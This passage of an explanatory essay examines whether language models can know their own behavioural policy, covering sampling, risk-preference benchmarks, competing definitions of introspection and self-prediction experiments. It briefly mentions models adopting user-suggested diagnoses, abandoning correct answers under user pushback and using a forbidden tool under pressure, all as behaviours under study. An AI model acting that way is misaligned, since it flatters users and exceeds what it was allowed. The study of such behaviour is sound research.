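# What it would mean for a trained network to know its own policy

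## What a language model's policy is and how the model can be asked about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these assistants how they would act in some situation, how often they give in when a user objects, and what they are trying to achieve. The assistants answer fluently in the first person, but researchers disagree about whether those answers ever amount to knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models can predict about their own behaviour, points out that tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet once it is in use. If a model could accurately report what it would do in the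 rest, its developers could learn about behaviour they had not tested.

### From a text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes what happens when a user types a question. Software first joins the question to whatever came before it, including the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer puts at the start. It then splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network processes these lists through its layers and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. This run from text to scores is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

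Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so whatever a model picks up from examples in a conversation is gone when the conversation ends.

The scores become probabilities through a formula called the softmax. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ, its probability is

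p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, four candidate words have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. At 0.5 the top word rises to 59 percent and at 0.1 to 95 percent, while at 10 the four are nearly level. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different occasions. As the temperature approaches zero the top token always wins, and the same text always yields the same answer.

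Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights. Later stages, together called post-training, use examples of instructions with good responses, comparisons between better and worse responses, and problems whose answers a program can check. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many current models have also learned to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. When a model acts as an agent, such as by searching the web or running a program, it chooses actions the same way it chooses words, by producing tokens, which other software then carries out.

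### The policy and where it is stored

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. There it means the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*, written π(a|s). In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models, with any sequence of tokens as the state and the next word as the action. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) explicitly says that the state is the full text so far, not a hidden activation inside the network, as the word "state" might suggest.

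A language model is a network with its weights, and its policy is the function the network computes from any input text to the probabilities of the possible outputs. The policy covers whole answers as well as single tokens, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Some papers, such as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), use "model" and "policy" interchangeably, but it helps to keep them apart when discussing self-knowledge.

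Suppose a prompt asks a model to choose between two options by answering with one letter. Option A is a sure 50 dollars, and option B is an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. At a temperature of 1, the forward pass gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Those probabilities are the model's policy for that prompt. Given the same prompt fifty times, the model will answer A about forty times. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of A to about 0.94 without changing any weights, so a statement about how often a model does something assumes a temperature.

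The invented numbers are close to real ones. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine assistant models choices between sure amounts and even gambles, with stakes of up to £12. When the two options had the same expected value, as they do here, eight of the models took the gamble on 10.8 to 38.1 percent of trials. The ninth, GPT-4o mini, took it on 56.6 percent.

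A chain of thought complicates the picture a little. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of A is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

P(A|s) = Σ π(c|s) · π(A|s,c), summed over every chain of thought *c*

A model can lean towards A when it must answer immediately and towards B after reasoning. Both tendencies belong to the same policy, conditioned on different preceding text. Post-training can shift how likely the model is to give each answer after reasoning, by changing which reasoning it tends to write or which answer follows from that reasoning.

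The weights specify how to compute these probabilities for whatever text the model is given, rather than storing them in a table. A table would be far too large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of just twenty tokens. Similarly, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 determines its solutions, 2 and 3, but someone has to do the algebra to find them.

### Four kinds of fact about a policy

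"What would you do?" can ask for quite different things, and a model might be good at answering one and hopeless at another.

The narrowest thing a model can be asked about its policy is its next output on one prompt. In the lottery, that is the letter the model will give or, more exactly, the probabilities of the two letters, 0.8 and 0.2. A single forward pass on that prompt gives these probabilities.

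One can also ask about a property of the output. If the prompt lets the model explain its choice, the question might be whether the explanation will mention expected value, whether the model will refuse to play, or what its second word will be. Naphade and colleagues treat each such property as the average of some measure *g* over the continuations the policy would produce. The property can be far more predictable than the wording. A model might have thousands of ways to phrase a refusal, each very unlikely, and still refuse 95 times in 100.

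A disposition, as the term applies here, is a regularity across many prompts, such as how often a model takes the safe option or gives in to pushback. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured one with a version of the lottery. The model chose between a gamble that paid 20 units of play money or nothing, at even odds, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 units. The researchers put each choice to the model fifty times and used the answers to estimate its certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would take either option half the time. An amount well below the gamble's expected value of 10 means that the model gives up expected winnings for certainty. The average was 7.57 for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for the newer GPT-5.6. The second figure counts as neutral towards risk because the sure amounts rose in whole units, so a model that follows expected value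 and takes the sure amount when the two are equal will switch between 9 and 10.

A model's choice between 50 dollars and an even chance of 100 reveals little by itself, because the two options have the same expected value. A strongly risk-averse model and a model that only breaks ties towards the sure thing would both choose the 50 dollars, and only other prompts could distinguish them.

The rate also depends on which prompts are included. In the play-money lottery, changing the order of the options moved the estimate for Claude Opus 5 by 0.95 units but did not move the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 switched to the sure amount at 7.98 units when the prompt made a person the beneficiary, and at 9.10 when the winnings were supposedly its own. In gambles for dollars, it gave up about 5 percent of the expected value for certainty when that value was 10 dollars, and roughly 15 percent when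 it was 10 million. So "How cautious are you?" has no single correct answer unless the question specifies the choice, who benefits and how the prompt is worded. A model that gave a confident figure without asking for these details could be right about one set of prompts and wrong about another.

The last kind of fact, a goal that would explain the rates, is the one people most often want and the hardest to establish from outside. Mikaelson and colleagues note that someone who prefers a small certain sum to a chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the larger sum. Different explanations can fit the same choices. For example, one agent might weigh chances correctly but value money by its square root, so that 100 dollars is worth only twice as much as 25. Another might value every dollar equally but treat an even chance of winning as if it were one in four. Given an even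 chance of 100 dollars or nothing, each would swap it for any sure amount above 25 dollars. They would also agree for any other prize, as long as losing pays nothing. If the prize is 100 dollars and losing pays 36, the first agent values the gamble at 64 dollars and the second at 52.

More prompts can therefore rule out some explanations, though the number of possible explanations also grows. Mikaelson and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's choices mimic the attitudes to risk it predicts its users have, in which case the "goal" behind the caution has nothing to do with money.

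The weights, the temperature and the text of the prompts together determine the first three kinds of fact. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could calculate the chance of each letter, the chance of a refusal and the rate over any stated set of prompts. If a goal is the most compact description of how a model behaves, the policy also determines the goal. If a goal is a mechanism inside the network, finding it requires examining the weights, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Naphade and colleagues make the same distinction, between introspection about the policy and introspection that also covers the parameters, their word for the weights. Under either definition, the weights determine the answer to the extent that there is one, and the answer may be that no single goal fits. The weights can determine all these facts without the network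 containing a sentence, or anything like a sentence, that states them.

### How a model produces a self-report

The same model can also be asked, "How would you describe your attitude to risk?" The software splits the question into tokens, the network runs a forward pass, and a word such as "cautious" gets a high probability. The model has no separate channel for talking about itself. A self-report, meaning any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, states or goals, is another output of the policy for a particular text. It can be true only if it fits the policy's outputs for other texts, such as the many prompts that offer a lottery.

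Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model's descriptions of itself match its policy. Pretraining rewards the network for predicting what people wrote, and people who write "I" are describing themselves. Later stages add text in which an AI assistant is the speaker. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced this change by counting phrases. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, but is common in the post-training data that the study examined. Sentences that begin "I don't have" show the same shift. In two pretraining collections, the next word is "time" three to four times as often as "access". In two sets of post-training data, it is "access" about seven to nine times as often as "time". An assistant's way of talking about itself is thus largely present in its training text before anyone has observed how that particular model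 behaves.

A model could call itself cautious because assistants in its training data do, regardless of how it chooses when offered a lottery. Developers could also fine-tune it on lottery choices alone, with no questions about its attitude to risk. Only an experiment can show whether its description of itself would then change along with its choices.

Researchers have proposed several sources for true self-reports. One is inference from outputs, in which the model describes its own earlier behaviour, perhaps from the same conversation, as an observer would. Another is generic knowledge about AI assistants, which *Strangers to Themselves* contrasts with a model's knowledge of its own tendencies. In self-simulation, the network internally runs the computation that would make the choice and reports the result. In inner monitoring, the network would track its own internal states; *A mechanistic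 study of language model introspection* (2026) requires, among other things, that a report from this source be accurate and change when the state changes. A single learned change may also produce both a habit and the description of it. This could explain why the models mentioned in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) call themselves risk-seeking after fine-tuning on risky choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for a related sign, computation shared by the decision and the report. Several of these sources could contribute to the same answer.

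## The difference between having a policy and knowing it

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. This rule is the thermostat's policy, since it fixes an output for every input. The thermostat does not know the rule. It cannot state the rule, check it or use it for anything except switching the heating. A language model can at least produce sentences about its own policy, but this alone does not show that it knows the policy.

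### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Gilbert Ryle argued that being able to do something well is different from knowing truths about it, and that knowing such truths, however many, does not amount to having the ability. He imagines a strong chess player who gives a weak one every rule and tactical maxim. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about how to apply the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too.

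Conversely, a strong player may never have put her tactics into words, and might not recognise them if someone else did. Ryle calls it a shuffle to say that she knows the maxims "implicitly", because this assumes that every ability must really be a stock of truths. Similarly, a language model's weights determine how often it takes the safe option in a lottery, but this doesn't show that the model implicitly knows the rate. A thermostat's setting determines when the heating comes on in the same way, so by this argument the thermostat would know its rule too.

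Ryle also points out that stating a judgement is one more activity, which a person can do well or badly. The same is true of a language model. It picks the words of a self-description the same way it picks a letter in the lottery, and it can be good at one and bad at the other.

Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense. In ordinary English, people can say that a trained puppy knows how to sit on command or that it knows that it should, and mean the same thing, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) dates the current debate about Ryle's distinction to 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against him that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The outcome of that debate matters little here, because even if a good chess player's skill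 consists of knowing truths about how to win, she may have no idea how often she trades queens.

### Four conditions for knowing one's policy

The criterion used here is functional, meaning that it depends on what a system can do with information and leaves open whether the system is conscious. A model knows a fact about its policy if it meets four conditions: its report of the fact is accurate, the report is specific to that model, the report would change if the policy changed, and the model can use the same information for other tasks.

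Accuracy means that the report matches what the policy does on the prompts the report covers, a condition that rules out invention. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, ending with reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm, which it had no way of doing. Human writers describe their work in such terms, and the training data presumably contain many examples.

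A model's report about itself can be accurate and still carry no information specific to that model. "I sometimes make mistakes" is true of every language model, and any of them could have learned to say it from its training text. A report is specific to a model only if it correctly describes something on which comparable models differ. In the play-money lotteries described earlier, GPT-4.1 was cautious and GPT-5.6 was neutral towards risk. If both would describe themselves as "fairly careful", that description does not show that either knows its own attitude to risk.

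The third condition, tracking, is that a model's report of its policy would change if the policy did. If a developer fine-tunes a cautious model only on bold choices and it still calls itself cautious, its earlier report was true but did not depend on its behaviour. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, gives the example of a medical model that tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests. If its developers train this tendency out, the model's account of how it reaches a diagnosis should change too. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for tracking by changing a model's behaviour and checking whether its predictions about itself changed to match.

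Only some changes to a model fairly test whether its reports track its behaviour. New punctuation habits should not affect a report about risk, and fine-tuning that ruins a model's ability to answer questions reveals nothing about what it knew before. The behaviour also has to influence the report. Li wants the report to influence the behaviour too, so that training the medical model to say it ignores users' suggestions would make it ignore them. That could be a good way to control a model, but a model does not learn about itself just by coming to fit its own description.

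The last condition is that the model can use what it knows about its policy. Naphade and colleagues describe introspection about a policy as having accurate beliefs that are "decision-relevant", and the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, whose definition Comșa and Shanahan draw on, require that a system can use what it represents about itself to control its current behaviour. A model that knows it is cautious about money should be able to forecast its choice in an unfamiliar lottery, or warn a user who has asked for risk-neutral advice. A model that can only produce the sentence "I am cautious" resembles Ryle's weak player reciting maxims.

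The tasks should include some that nobody built or trained the system to do with the information. Otherwise an engineer could satisfy the criterion by giving a thermostat a display that shows its setting and an app that uses the setting to forecast the gas bill. The display would be accurate, specific and always up to date. Such a device arguably knows one fact about its policy, but that knowledge is very limited.

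None of the four conditions requires the model to have an advantage over anyone else in knowing its policy. Someone who learns from her bank statement that she overspends still knows it, even if someone at the bank noticed first. Researchers have mostly tried to define introspection, which is only one way of getting such knowledge.

### Five definitions of introspection

Binder and colleagues say that a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report it. M2 may learn from the data through fine-tuning or by reading them in its prompt. One of their examples is a model that correctly says "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If its training data include a lot of negative feedback on such sums, another model could draw the same conclusion from the data, so this is probably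 not introspection. Without such feedback, it could be. The definition doesn't specify how M1 gets the fact. It is also hard to apply literally. In their experiments, they gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour instead of M1's whole training set, assuming this was roughly as good.

Comșa and Shanahan look for a causal link instead. On their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects when it correctly describes one of its internal states or mechanisms, and that state or mechanism helped cause the description. The model needs no special access and can even work from its own visible output. For example, it introspects when it correctly judges from a sentence it has just written whether its sampling temperature is high or low, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. Gemini's account of the elephant poem does not qualify, because imitation of human writers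 explains it better than any link to what happened inside the model.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider this too permissive in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They require a process that yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider who has no special knowledge of the situation and uses the same amount of computation or less, ignoring differences due only to hardware. The process can still make mistakes. Their reason is practical, since asking the model has no advantage over using an external evaluator if an outsider can do just as well by the same method. They also suggest that one might exclude very low-level states, since quickly finding the value of a single neuron would not intuitively count as introspection.

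Naphade and colleagues define introspection as a computation on the policy. Let *f* be any operation that takes the policy π and a text *s* and returns some property, such as the second word of the model's answer. A model is *f*-introspective if it can directly compute *f*(π(a|s), s) with high accuracy. A model could therefore be introspective about second words but not about refusals. One of their operations takes an answer and returns the prompt that most probably produced it. They forbid chain of thought so that the model cannot write out its answer and then read the property from it, though it could still simulate the answer inside the forward pass. They compare the model with an outsider only in their experiments, not in the definition.

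Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set the highest bar. They start from a version of privileged access. Let *t* be a text, *h*(*t*) the activations it produces, and *y*(*t*) a label computed from those activations, for example whether one of them is high or low. They require that

I(t; y) is low and I(h; y) is high

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In other words, the text should reveal little about the label and the activations should reveal a lot.

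A single network with fixed weights cannot meet this requirement as literally stated. The text determines the activations and the activations determine the label, so if high and low labels are equally common, both quantities equal one bit. Anyone who can run the network can get the label from the text. The requirement makes sense if it concerns an observer who lacks the weights or the compute to run them, which makes it similar to the compute limit in Song and colleagues.

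Singh and colleagues regard privileged access as necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a language model does involves its activations. When it labels a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody says that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. They define introspection as a second-order process, meaning a computation whose input represents another computation in the same system. Evidence for such a process would be that the two computations can vary independently. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one has a much better sense of when she is right, and disturbing certain prefrontal areas can damage that sense without affecting accuracy. They think behaviour alone could not establish a second-order process in a model. Researchers would also have to examine the mechanism, for example by finding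 an intervention that disrupts the model's reports about its behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

### Four hard cases

In the first case, from Song and colleagues, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes her and shows her the thermometer. She correctly says that she has a fever. A model would be in a similar position if its prompt contained a record of its own past choices.

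The other three cases are models. One outputs "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" because its developer put the name in the system prompt. Another outputs "I am honest" in response to every question about its character, and happens to be honest. The last retrieves its answers from a look-up table. Its developers measured its behaviour on thousands of prompts and stored a true sentence for each question someone might ask. The table below gives my reading of each account. The top row is about knowledge and the others are about introspection.

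| Account | Thermometer | Own name | "I am honest" | Look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions | Yes | No | No | No, it goes out of date |
| Binder and colleagues | No | No | No, unless the sentence arose by chance | No |
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes, according to their critics | No | No | Arguably yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | No | Only if outsiders lack the table |
| Naphade and colleagues | Depends on "directly" | No | Yes, trivially | Yes, for the prompts it covers |
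| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

The woman with the thermometer knows that she has a fever. Her report is accurate and about her, it would have been different if the reading had been normal, and she can use it to decide whether to go to work. But she did not find out by introspection. Song and colleagues use the case against the lightweight definition, because the fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report. Comșa and Shanahan have a possible answer, because they also say that a report should rest on the model's "internal activity at the time of generating the self-report", and a reading from some time ago does not obviously meet that description. It is unclear how the definition in Naphade and colleagues applies, because they do not say whether a model that reads the answer in its prompt has computed it "directly".

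None of the accounts treats a model's statement of its own name, such as "GPT-4o", as self-knowledge, though their reasons differ. Binder and colleagues discuss this example and consider it unlikely to be introspective, since the name probably comes from the prompt or the fine-tuning data. If the system prompt is secret, the model has an easy advantage over outsiders, so Song and colleagues can exclude the case only because a name is not an internal state. The four conditions exclude it because the name does not track the policy, which fine-tuning can change a great deal without changing the name. The name could still be useful to the model if it was trained on what people have published about GPT-4o.

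The model that always calls itself honest shows a gap in the operator definition. Let *f* be 1 when the model's answer is honest and 0 when it is not. For this model *f* is always 1, so it can compute *f* perfectly by always outputting 1. Naphade and colleagues avoid such cases by choosing tasks on which different models give very different outputs, but their definition allows them. A model can also satisfy Binder and colleagues' definition by luck. Normally M2 would learn to output "I am honest" from the same training data. If M1 does so only because of an accident in how its training began, M2 might not, and M1 would then pass. Their experiment on changed behaviour would catch this, because it tests whether a model's self-reports track changes in its behaviour.

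The look-up table separates two definitions that otherwise look alike. Binder and colleagues give the outsider the training data, which would include the table, so the outsider can recite it too and the model has no advantage. Song and colleagues give the outsider no special knowledge. If the developers keep the table secret, the model meets this second definition, because retrieving a sentence takes far less computation than measuring the model's behaviour again and is more reliable than any guess. Song and colleagues accept that their definition does not capture every intuition about extreme cases, and this seems to be one. The lightweight definition has the same trouble here as with the thermometer, because the model's behaviour caused the measurements, which caused the entries.

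The table fails under the four conditions because nobody updates it when the policy changes. Li describes a real version of this problem, in which training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour and make the explanations it has just learned false. If the developers repeated the measurements after every change, the table would track the policy as a thermometer tracks temperature. The remaining question would be whether the model could use the entries for anything besides reciting them.

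A more realistic disagreement concerns self-simulation, where the model runs the choice internally and reports the result. Binder and colleagues suggest this as a natural mechanism for introspection, and it also fits the operator definition. For Song and colleagues it may not count, since an outsider could put the original question to the model and look at the answer with no more computation. Singh and colleagues would call it ordinary processing unless there were evidence of a separate second-order process. They could all still agree on what the model did and how accurate its report was. The four conditions matter more than whether the process is called introspection when deciding whether to believe a self-report. The comparison with an outsider matters when deciding whether to ask the model at all instead of testing it.

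### The network and the character

When an assistant writes "I am cautious", it is unclear what "I" refers to. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who co-wrote the lightweight definition, has compared chat assistants to actors. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* summarizes his view as saying that the network plays a character, which people can usefully describe as having beliefs and desires that the network itself does not have. With another system prompt, the same network might play a reckless gambler.

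The network's policy is fairly easy to separate from the character's. The network's policy, π(a|s), covers every possible text. The character's policy, π(a|c,s), is the same function restricted to texts that begin with *c*, the text that sets up the character. "I am cautious" can be true of the assistant under its usual system prompt and false of the same weights under a different one. Most users only need to know about the character's policy, because they deal with the assistant. A developer who worries about what a hostile prompt could bring out needs to know about the network's policy, and the assistant's description of itself may be little help.

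Zakharova compares an introspective-sounding character's statements about itself to a fictional person's diary, in which nobody is really introspecting, however detailed it is. This is a fair warning against taking first-person statements at face value, but the comparison has a limit. A novelist can make a character a coward by writing that he is one, whereas an assistant's choices come from forward passes on other prompts and can contradict what it has written about itself.

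The paper's main objection is that introspection takes time, and so needs a subject who lasts through it. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova points out that each step of a conversation with a language model is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and that many models send each query through only some of their sub-networks. The text of the conversation connects the steps. On Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, a person can persist without any deeper self if their memories, beliefs and desires cause one another in the right way. A transcript that the network rereads at every step does not seem to be that kind of connection.

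A further objection concerns mistaken identity. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about what she feels, but it would be odd for her to wonder whether someone else feels it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and Zakharova, following Sydney Shoemaker, considers it essential to introspection. A model that estimates its sampling temperature from a paragraph it has written lacks this immunity. It could reason the same way about another model's paragraph, so it makes sense to ask whether the temperature it estimated is its own.

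Zakharova adds that if self-monitoring were enough, introspection would be everywhere. Thermostats in different rooms of a smart heating system share their readings, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone, but no one thinks the system introspects. I agree, but the example is a problem for broad definitions of introspection more than for the four conditions. The system reports its input, the temperature of the rooms, but does not report the rule by which it responds or put that rule to any new use.

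Comșa and Shanahan anticipated the worry about continuity, which is that any model can take over another model's conversation and carry on as if it had been there from the start. They therefore asked for the text and the self-report in a single response, which they treat as one operation by one entity. Zakharova also concedes that a subject that exists for only one forward pass could conceivably introspect. For knowledge of a policy, I think a better reply is that the policy persists even if no subject does. The weights are the same from one turn to the next and in every data centre that holds a copy. Together with a fixed system prompt, they give the report something stable to describe, so it can be true or false even if the model has no self.

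The point about mistaken identity is harder to answer, and I think it is correct for reports based on text. If someone pastes another model's answers into a conversation as though the assistant had written them, an assistant that judges itself by the transcript will describe the other model's habits as its own. Self-simulation is less prone to this error because the weights that run the simulation are the same ones that would make the choice, so the model does not need to identify itself first. If the provider switches to another model halfway through the conversation, the new model will both run the simulation and make the choice.

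A model asked about "you" may not be answering about itself. When Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict another, they still used the wording "suppose you were asked", so the model learned to answer questions about "you" with facts about the other model.

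## Inference from one's own outputs and from general knowledge of AI

People learn what a colleague is like by watching what she does and applying what they know about people in general. On the simplest account of self-knowledge, they learn about themselves in the same way, and a language model could too. It would need evidence about its behaviour and some background knowledge, but no faculty for looking inward. Psychologists and philosophers originally developed this account to explain human self-knowledge.

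### Self-observation in people

In the late 1960s, the social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, according to which people partly infer their attitudes and emotions from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, especially when their inner cues are weak. For example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread may answer that he must, because he is always eating it, and his wife could give the same answer for the same reason.

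The circumstances matter because they may be enough to explain the behaviour. Experimenters in that period often had people write an essay against their own views. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) recount in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that writers who had little reason to agree to write the essay usually moved towards the position they had argued for, while those who were coerced or heavily bribed did not. On Bem's theory, this is because a large payment explains why the writer wrote the essay, so she need not infer that she believes it.

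Bem and a colleague, McConnell, also asked such writers what they had thought a week earlier. Those who had changed their minds gave their new opinion as their old one. They reported their current opinion correctly without knowing that it had changed.

In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when a slide announced an electric shock, but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were meaningless. They had apparently concluded from the false heartbeat that snakes did not frighten them much. But when asked how frightened they were, they did not report less fear. In most of the studies they reviewed that measured both behaviour and verbal reports, Nisbett and Wilson found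 that only the behaviour changed. So even if people infer facts about themselves from evidence, the inference that guides their behaviour may not be the one behind their reports.

Nisbett and Wilson explain the reports by proposing that people consult a theory. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause and name it. Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence is a fake consumer survey. According to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, the researchers set up in a shopping mall and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. Since the pairs were identical, no difference between them could have caused the preference.

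Such a theory is often right. Someone who blames a bad night on a barking dog is probably correct, and so is a neighbour who makes the same guess. Nisbett and Wilson expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. In their view, neither kind of report comes from direct awareness.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. It argues that a shopper can be aware of making a decision without being aware of what influenced it, and that working out the influence afterwards is reasoning, so mistakes there should not count against introspection. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not help much with knowledge of a policy. The shoppers' preference for whatever lay on the right was a disposition, and they did not know they had it. Language models have similar tendencies.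 For example, option order affected Claude Opus 5's choices in the play-money lottery.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has developed the most general version of the account, notably in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). People understand one another through what psychologists call mindreading, the faculty for guessing what someone thinks from their words, actions and situation. Carruthers argues that people learn about their own judgements and decisions through the same faculty. In their own case it can also use their inner speech, mental images and feelings, which would explain why people usually know themselves better than they know others.

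His main argument relies on mistakes like the shoppers'. People tend to misread themselves where an observer with the same misleading cues would, and they cannot tell these cases from the ones they get right. If they normally had direct access to their decisions, they should notice when it was missing. Critics reply that people could have direct access and still fall back on interpretation without noticing. Confabulation shows that people sometimes interpret themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they never have direct access.

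The idea applies fairly easily to language models. Comșa and Shanahan place their lightweight definition of introspection in this family of theories and compare a chain of thought to the inner monologue that people report. A model processes its own chain of thought as input text, just as it processes the user's words.

### What a model has to go on

A language model could draw on its outputs in the current conversation, on training text about that particular model, or on generic knowledge of AI assistants. These sources differ in how well they could meet the conditions for knowing a policy.

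A model's outputs in the conversation are the most promising source of evidence about its policy. A model that has just answered ten lottery questions can count how often it took the safe option. The count is specific to that model and would change if its policy did. But ten answers are a small sample. Even if they were independent, a model that takes the safe option 80 percent of the time would take it six times or fewer in about one of every eight sets of ten questions. In a real conversation the answers are not independent, because the model sees its earlier choices and may stay consistent with them.

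Training text can contain facts about a particular model. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of architectural details, which a model could learn as it learns any other fact. The model also has to know that the facts are about itself. In another of the paper's examples, a system knows that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but it sends none because it does not know that it is one of them.

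Text about a model also tends to appear after its release, too late to be included in its training data. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right model family every time, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude in half of its answers. The models had more trouble with exact names. When reasoning about a list of candidate models, GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model. Developers can teach a model its name during post-training, but they seldom know in advance how often the finished model will give in to pushback.

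A model can infer far more about its policy from general knowledge of AI than from its own outputs. Anyone who has read about chat assistants knows that they tend to agree with users and avoid giving offence. A chat assistant can apply this to itself and will often be right. But such a report is about chat assistants in general, so it would not change if the model's own policy changed.

### Guessing the temperature from a sentence

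Comșa and Shanahan's temperature experiment combines a model's own output with generic knowledge. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and it sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low", because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

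Both answers were correct. Comșa and Shanahan offered them as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right, though they note that it was sometimes wrong.

Song and colleagues suspected that the model was judging how creative the sentence was, regardless of what had made it creative. They asked four newer models for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which produced 567 sentences per model.

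All four models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked to write a crazy sentence and a low one when asked to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about fictional creatures than when it was about elephants.

People in the essay experiments considered why they had written what they did. The models had equally good reason to do so, because the word "crazy" in the prompt fully explained a crazy sentence, but they still treated the sentence as evidence about the temperature. A model could avoid this error in reasoning about evidence even without introspective access.

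Song and colleagues then tested whether models judge the temperature of their own sentences better than other models do. They took the sentences from the two ends of the temperature range and gave each one, with a description of the request, to all four models. Models that reflected on a sentence straight after writing it judged its temperature no better than other models that read it, and none of the methods did better than chance.

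If nobody can tell the temperature from one sentence, we would expect the writer and the readers to tie, and we can learn little from that tie about tasks where the evidence is better. The tie is still evidence against any direct access to the temperature, which would have helped the writer even when the sentence did not. The experiment also does not show how well Gemini 1.0 Pro would have done, because Google had withdrawn it by then. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen that model because temperature affected its writing more than its successor's.

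Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model able to run programs could sample several answers to the same question and measure how similar they are, a known way of estimating a model's uncertainty. The model could estimate its sampling temperature the same way, because answers sampled near zero would be almost identical. An outsider could run the same program, so this would not be introspection by Song and colleagues' definition, but it would still give the model knowledge about itself.

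### Forecasting nine kinds of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar asked about behaviour that matters more to users than temperature does. They measured how often models did various things, asked the models to forecast those rates, and checked whether the forecasts contained anything specific to the model that made them.

They used nine evaluations:

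- discrimination by age, gender and race in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of a forbidden tool under pressure
- accuracy on multiple-choice questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
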